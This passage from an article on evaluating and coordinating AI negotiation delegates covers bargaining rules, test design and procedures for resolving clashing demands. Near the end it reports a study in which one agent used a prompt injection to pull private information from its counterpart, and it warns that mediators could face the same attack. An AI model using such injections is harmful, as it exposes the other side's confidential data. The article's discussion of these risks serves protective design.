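| Scale invariance, zero | 100 units, no deal scores 0 | 40 points added to all of side 1's scores, including no deal | Same split in units |
| IIA | Every split of 100 units | No split gives side 2 more than 50 | Same split |
| Individual monotonicity | Contracts worth 0/100, 50/100 and 100/0 | The same, plus 100/70 | Side 2 gets no less |
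| Disagreement-point monotonicity | Side 1 gets 0 without a deal | Side 1 gets 20 without a deal | Side 1 gets no less |
| Superadditivity | Workshop hours in one negotiation, the van in another | One package | Neither firm gets less |
| Gain and loss wording | A new rent of $1,100 as $100 more than now | The same rent as $100 less than moving | Same rent |

A failed test is more useful if the size of the error suggests its cause. In the unit test, a delegate that equalises both sides' points will move from 50 units to 33. In the zero test, a delegate that assumes having no deal is worth zero will maximise (x + 40)(100 − x) and settle for 30. The two changes should be tested separately, because a delegate that fails a test that combines them could be making either mistake.

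The IIA test caps only one side, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules predict the same split when both sides have an equal cap. With the one-sided cap, a Nash delegate stays at 50 and a Kalai–Smorodinsky delegate for side 1 asks for 67. The tester can also compare the model directly with people by using the short lists from the human decoy experiments, such as (40, 120) and (65, 55) with and without (55, 45). Adding (5, 5) instead of (55, 45) is a good control because that contract is worse for both sides than either original, so any shift can be attributed to the longer list.

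The monotonicity test works only if the sides can mix contracts, such as by using one for part of the year and another for the rest. Side 2 then loses from the new contract under the Nash rule and gains under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the sides must choose a single contract, the new one changes the outcome from 50/100 to 100/70 under both rules, so the test can't distinguish them.

The superadditivity test needs the van for a similar reason. Packaging only the hours helps both firms under all three main rules, but adding the van hurts firm 2 under the Nash rule.

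A delegate that always concedes would pass most of these tests, as the introduction explained. The tester should therefore also swap the two sides of a symmetric problem and check that the delegate does equally well on both.

### Measuring the deviation

Language models give different answers to the same question, so a single pair of negotiations proves little. For each problem, the tester can run both descriptions many times, convert the agreements back into units and compare the averages. If m is side 1's average under the first description and m′ its average under the second, the deviation for an axiom that requires the same result is

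|m′ − m|

In the monotonicity tests, only a change in the wrong direction counts as a deviation. If side 2 should get no less, the deviation is the fall in its average payoff, or zero if the average rises.

Chance alone will make |m′ − m| larger than zero. To find out by how much, the tester should also compare two batches of runs that use the same description. If batches with the same description differ by 3 units on average, and batches with the original and rescaled descriptions differ by 11, the delegate is responding to the scale.

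The number of runs needed depends on how much the delegate's agreements vary. If its agreements on one problem have a standard deviation of 10 units, detecting a 5-unit shift with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 63 runs of each description. Detecting the 17-unit shifts predicted above takes fewer than ten.

More runs can't make up for a narrow choice of problems. The price audit's 113,472 trials cover only 12 pairs of products, and it warns that the results may not carry over to other pairs. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports 1,644 calls to language models but appropriately bases its statistical inference on paired games, so repeated calls within a game don't count as independent evidence.

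Counting how often a delegate picks a contract doesn't distinguish well between strong framing effects, because they all push the frequency close to 100%. A tester can instead measure the effect in payoff points. If adding a decoy contract, (55, 45), makes the delegate choose (65, 55) more often, the tester can lower side 1's payoff in (65, 55) until the original frequency returns. If that happens at 58, the decoy was worth 7 points of side 1's payoff.

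Researchers should report failed talks separately. Liang and Xu count a failure as zero when they measure efficiency, but leave it out when they measure how the sides divide the profit. Both choices are reasonable, but a delegate that holds out for 50 and often gets nothing would look perfectly consistent on the second measure alone.

### Controls

The tester should present each description with the options in different orders and with different labels, and have each side open the talks equally often. The tester should report the results for each order before averaging them. A delegate that always takes the first contract will pass any test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in which the new contract comes last, and will look indifferent if the tester sees only the average.

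Each run should start in a fresh session so that the delegate can't remember the other version. The tester can ask the delegate, before it bargains, what each side would get from two or three deals. A delegate that gets these wrong has misread the problem, and its result is weak evidence about the effect of framing. Asking in a separate session is safer, since working out the payoffs might make the delegate more consistent than it would normally be.

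The counterpart can also spoil the comparison. Tests of units and wording should change only the delegate's description, not the counterpart's. When the list of options changes, a counterpart program that starts from its own best deal and concedes over time will violate IIA on its own, as the previous section showed. The tester could use a counterpart whose demands are fixed in advance, then repeat the test against a language model to see whether the result holds in ordinary conversation.

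## When the two delegates use different rules or see different options

A bargaining rule picks a payoff for both sides, but a delegate controls only what it offers and accepts. The examples so far have mostly assumed that the counterpart accepts the delegate's rule. If the counterpart has its own delegate, that delegate may follow a different rule or apply the same rule to a different list of options. The two sides may then make demands that no single deal can meet.

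### Reasonable demands that add up to 117

In the earlier 100-unit problem, side 2 can't use more than 50 units, and both delegates know this. The table shows what each delegate asks for under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

| Side 1's delegate | Side 2's delegate | Side 1 asks for | Side 2 asks for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | 100 |
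| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 67 | 50 | 117 |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 | 33 | 83 |

In the third row, each delegate follows a defensible rule, but both principals get nothing if neither delegate gives way. In the last row, the delegates agree easily but leave 17 units unclaimed unless one of them notices.

Two delegates that use the same rule can also make incompatible demands. Suppose both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but side 2's principal forgot to tell its delegate about the 50-unit limit. Side 1's delegate asks for 67 and side 2's asks for 50, so the total is 117 again. If each delegate wrongly believes that the other side has a 50-unit limit, both ask for 67.

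Nash delegates would ask for 50 each in all of these cases, because the even split is on both lists. IIA therefore helps delegates coordinate as well as resist manipulation, since they can disagree about distant options, but not about options near the agreement, and still make compatible demands. For example, if side 1's delegate believes that side 2 can use only 40 units, it will ask for 60 under the Nash rule, which clashes with side 2's demand for 50.

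### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in agents that learn by trial and error. Normative disagreement occurs when separately trained agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

In one of their games, two players each choose B or S, and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Maximising the sum of the payoffs favours B, and equalising them favours S. The Nash rule favours a coin toss between both choosing B and both choosing S, which gives player 1 an average of 3 and player 2 an average of 1.5.

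The researchers trained agents on repeated versions of this game and on a game in which players collect coins on a grid. For comparison, they also used two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then paired agents that had trained separately, as might happen when two companies deploy their own negotiators.

These pairs typically cooperated in the comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together when both agents pursued the same notion of the common good, and much worse when the two pursued different ones. Some agents in the coin game also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

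Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If an agent detected that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again at random from its own set. Coordination failed only when the two sets had no principle in common.

The disadvantage of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts either of two principles ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. In the 117-unit clash, a flexible delegate for side 1 would get 50 units against one that accepts only the Nash solution. That is better than nothing, but each principal would still prefer the other side's delegate to be the flexible one.

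The experiments used small learning programs that knew each other's rewards. Later work uses language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, includes a proof that players in a small version of the game can prefer different efficient equilibria, so they have to negotiate over which one to choose.

More recent results suggest that incompatible ideas of fairness are only part of the problem. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), language models reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. Pairs with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. Conflict escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7% of successful ones, so escalation could serve as a signal to change the procedure.

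*Sharing the Road* (2026) found that two aggressive agents agreed in 35% of cases when traffic densities were unequal but in only 6.67% when they were equal. Stastny and colleagues had argued that symmetric problems should be easier, because every impartial principle recommends the same outcome for them. If equal densities make the problem roughly symmetric, these agents probably failed because they demanded too much rather than because their standards of fairness differed. Fairer agents agreed more often but seem to have left some road space unallocated, much as the delegates do in the 83-unit case.

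Agents can also agree easily on poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that language models readily made deals in 160 commercial tasks, but only about 8% of the deals by Claude and GPT-5.4 were both close to efficient and reasonably even. None of these studies assigned different bargaining rules to the two sides, so they don't show how often conflicting rules would make real negotiations fail.

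### When neither side can back down

A clash is more dangerous if the delegates can commit irrevocably to their demands. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, talks fail when the agents commit to incompatible demands, such as 50% of a resource for one and 70% for the other. The model does not assume that the agents will coordinate on a bargaining rule or reach an equilibrium.

Agents can make conditional commitments before the talks. For example, an agent could demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. An agent might even avoid learning about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. But if both do this, they may lock in incompatible demands without knowing it.

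DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose a way to limit the damage in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting that takes place only if they choose the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2. Slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, the meeting doesn't take place.

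Each assistant can instead follow a renegotiation program:

1. Work out what would happen if both assistants kept to their original demands.
2. If the result is inefficient, check whether both programs name the same outcome as an improvement for both sides.
3. If they do, switch to that outcome. Otherwise, keep the original demand.

Here both could name slot 3. Adding this step doesn't weaken an assistant's original demand, because the demand changes only if both programs accept the same improvement. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, the paper proves that each player is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each principal.

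The guarantee is much weaker when the sides are dividing money. With the 50-unit limit on side 2, the lowest efficient payoffs are 50 for side 1 and 0 for side 2, so the guarantee is worth nothing to side 2. Without the limit, it is worth nothing to either side. The proof also requires programs that can read each other's code, and reading a language model's code wouldn't reveal much about its decisions. One option, based on DiGiovanni's later model, is to separate the main demands from a conditional renegotiation program around them, which might be easier to verify.

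### Letting the procedure choose the rule

Two delegates don't have to agree on a rule if the procedure leads them to one. In alternating offers, the sides take turns proposing deals, and each round of delay multiplies a deal's value by a discount factor δ slightly below 1. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows that, under standard conditions, only one agreement can result if neither side makes threats that it wouldn't want to carry out, and the sides reach it immediately.

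Let u be the pair of payoffs that side 1 proposes and v the pair that side 2 proposes, with no deal worth zero to both. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

u₂ = δv₂ and v₁ = δu₁

Therefore u₁u₂ = v₁v₂, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. They lie on either side of the Nash agreement, which has the highest product, and both converge to it as δ approaches 1.

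In the 117-unit clash, side 2 would propose 50 for itself, the most it can use, and would accept 50δ from side 1. If side 1 makes the first offer, it gets 55 units when δ is 0.9 and 50.5 when δ is 0.99. So with short delays, the procedure leads to the Nash agreement even if side 1's principal would prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky show in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that the result holds whether the sides settle because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. The scores and disagreement point have to match the reason. The disagreement point is talking forever without a deal if the sides are impatient, or what each would get after a breakdown if that is what they fear.

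Small changes to the procedure can move the outcome a long way. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe several:

- *Unequal patience.* If delay costs side 1 about 1% per round and side 2 about 2%, side 1 gets about two thirds of the units in a plain split.
- *A fixed fee per round.* If side 1 opens and pays the lower fee, it gets everything. If it pays the higher fee, it gets only an amount equal to side 2's fee. A platform that charges the two delegates differently could therefore decide the outcome.
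- *Binding commitments.* If side 1 can commit to holding out for a particular share, almost any division becomes possible again. The procedure can't be relied on to select the Nash agreement between agents like those in DiGiovanni's model.
- *Whole cents.* If the sides can divide a dollar only into whole cents and a round of delay costs less than 1%, any division can be an equilibrium.

The last problem may matter more for AI delegates than for people. If a $100 refund is divided in whole cents, the same argument applies once a round costs less than one cent, or 0.01% of the refund. When delegates exchange offers every few seconds, a round could easily cost less than that.

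Other procedures lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes an auction that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1984. Each side bids a probability, and the lower bidder proposes a compromise. If the other side rejects it and insists on its own best outcome, the talks collapse with the probability that the lower bidder bid.

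In the 117-unit clash, both sides bid one third. If side 1 proposes, side 2 can refuse and insist on 50 units, with a two-thirds chance of getting them. Refusing is worth 33 units on average, so side 1 offers 33 and keeps 67. If side 1 had bid only one fifth, refusing would be worth 40 units to side 2, and side 1 could keep only 60.

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn add an opening stage in which each side makes a claim. This leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement if the sides may revise their claims freely, and to the Nash agreement if they can't revise them at all. To see why, suppose side 1 claims 67, side 2 claims 50, and neither can revise. Side 2 would rather insist than accept 33 as long as the risk of collapse is below one third, while side 1 would rather insist than accept 50 only if the risk is below one quarter. Side 2 can tolerate more risk, so side 1 has to give way.

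A principal's instructions can limit how far a delegate may revise its claims, so they can help determine which rule governs the talks. In this model, a negotiator gains from more freedom to revise, which is a reason not to give a delegate a rigid opening demand.

Miyagawa's *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (2002) presents a four-stage procedure that can implement several bargaining rules. To switch between them, the designer changes only the formula that restricts a counterproposal in the second stage.

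| Procedure | Resulting rule | What the delegates must know | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers with short delays | Nash | Each other's scores, options and costs of delay | Enforce the turns |
| Moulin's auction | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each other's scores and options | Run the lottery that may end the talks |
| Miyagawa's four stages | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or relative utilitarian | Each other's scores and options | Set the formula and run the lotteries |

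These procedures don't require the platform to know anyone's preferences, but the delegates must know each other's. The procedures can therefore settle a disagreement over which rule to use, but they don't guarantee the same outcome when the delegates have different lists of options or private scores.

### Agreeing on a rule, a list or a mediator

The delegates could agree on a rule before they know the options. Once they know that side 2 has a 50-unit limit, changing from the Nash rule to Kalai–Smorodinsky moves 17 units to side 1, so they have a reason to argue about the rule. If each side is equally likely to have the limit, both rules give each side 50 units on average. Cautious principals might still prefer the Nash rule because it gives them 50 whichever side has the limit.

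*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that the Nash rule could be a good focal point (a choice that each side expects the other to expect) for agents that can't communicate. Agreeing on a rule early is fair only if both sides are equally uncertain about which rule favors them. A company that handles thousands of refunds already knows its usual limits and can propose a rule that suits it. Once the two sides agree on a rule, each also knows which inputs are worth misreporting.

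A shared, verified list solves the problem when two Kalai–Smorodinsky delegates see different limits. The remaining weakness is that a side can leave a limit off the list. Side 2 has a reason to do so, because it loses 17 units under this rule by disclosing its 50-unit limit.

Delegates also have to use the information they share. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents with different projects asked for equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents tended to fall back on an even split instead of finding out what each needed.

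A mediator can prevent both problems by privately collecting each delegate's options and scores, merging the options into one list and applying one rule. The delegates can still misreport their scores, and whoever runs the mediator can choose a rule that favours one side. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research in which third-party enforcement of norms reduced but did not eliminate fairness violations between language models, and offered no formal guarantees.

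A mediator also holds both sides' private information, which makes it a target. In Michelle Vaccaro's large negotiation study, one agent tried to extract private information from its counterpart with a prompt injection, a message written to make another model follow the attacker's instructions (Colliander 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). A mediator that reads free text from both delegates could face the same attack.

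AI companies could build common conventions into their models instead. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was studying norms for models that negotiate with one another, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026). The newspaper attributed this to a person familiar with the work, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company was also considering how wary a delegate should be of an AI counterpart and how often it should consult its user.

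A shared norm could settle which rule two delegates from the same company use, but it wouldn't bind a delegate from another company, which is the situation that worried Stastny and colleagues. If the norm is public, a counterpart also knows what to expect. If a delegate always falls back on the Nash rule after a deadlock, a counterpart that prefers the Nash outcome has a reason to cause a deadlock.

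As a last resort, the delegates can return to their principals, who can accept less or change the mandate. Colliander reports that Anthropic has explored asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document could also specify when the delegate must consult the user. However, a counterpart might stage a deadlock to reach a person who is easier to sway than the delegate, or who is tired of the dispute.

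Before asking their principals, the delegates can each recalculate their demands from the same list of options. If the demands now add up to 100, the dispute was about which options exist, and someone can check the facts. If they still add up to 117, the delegates are using different rules, and each principal needs to know what they could lose by holding out.
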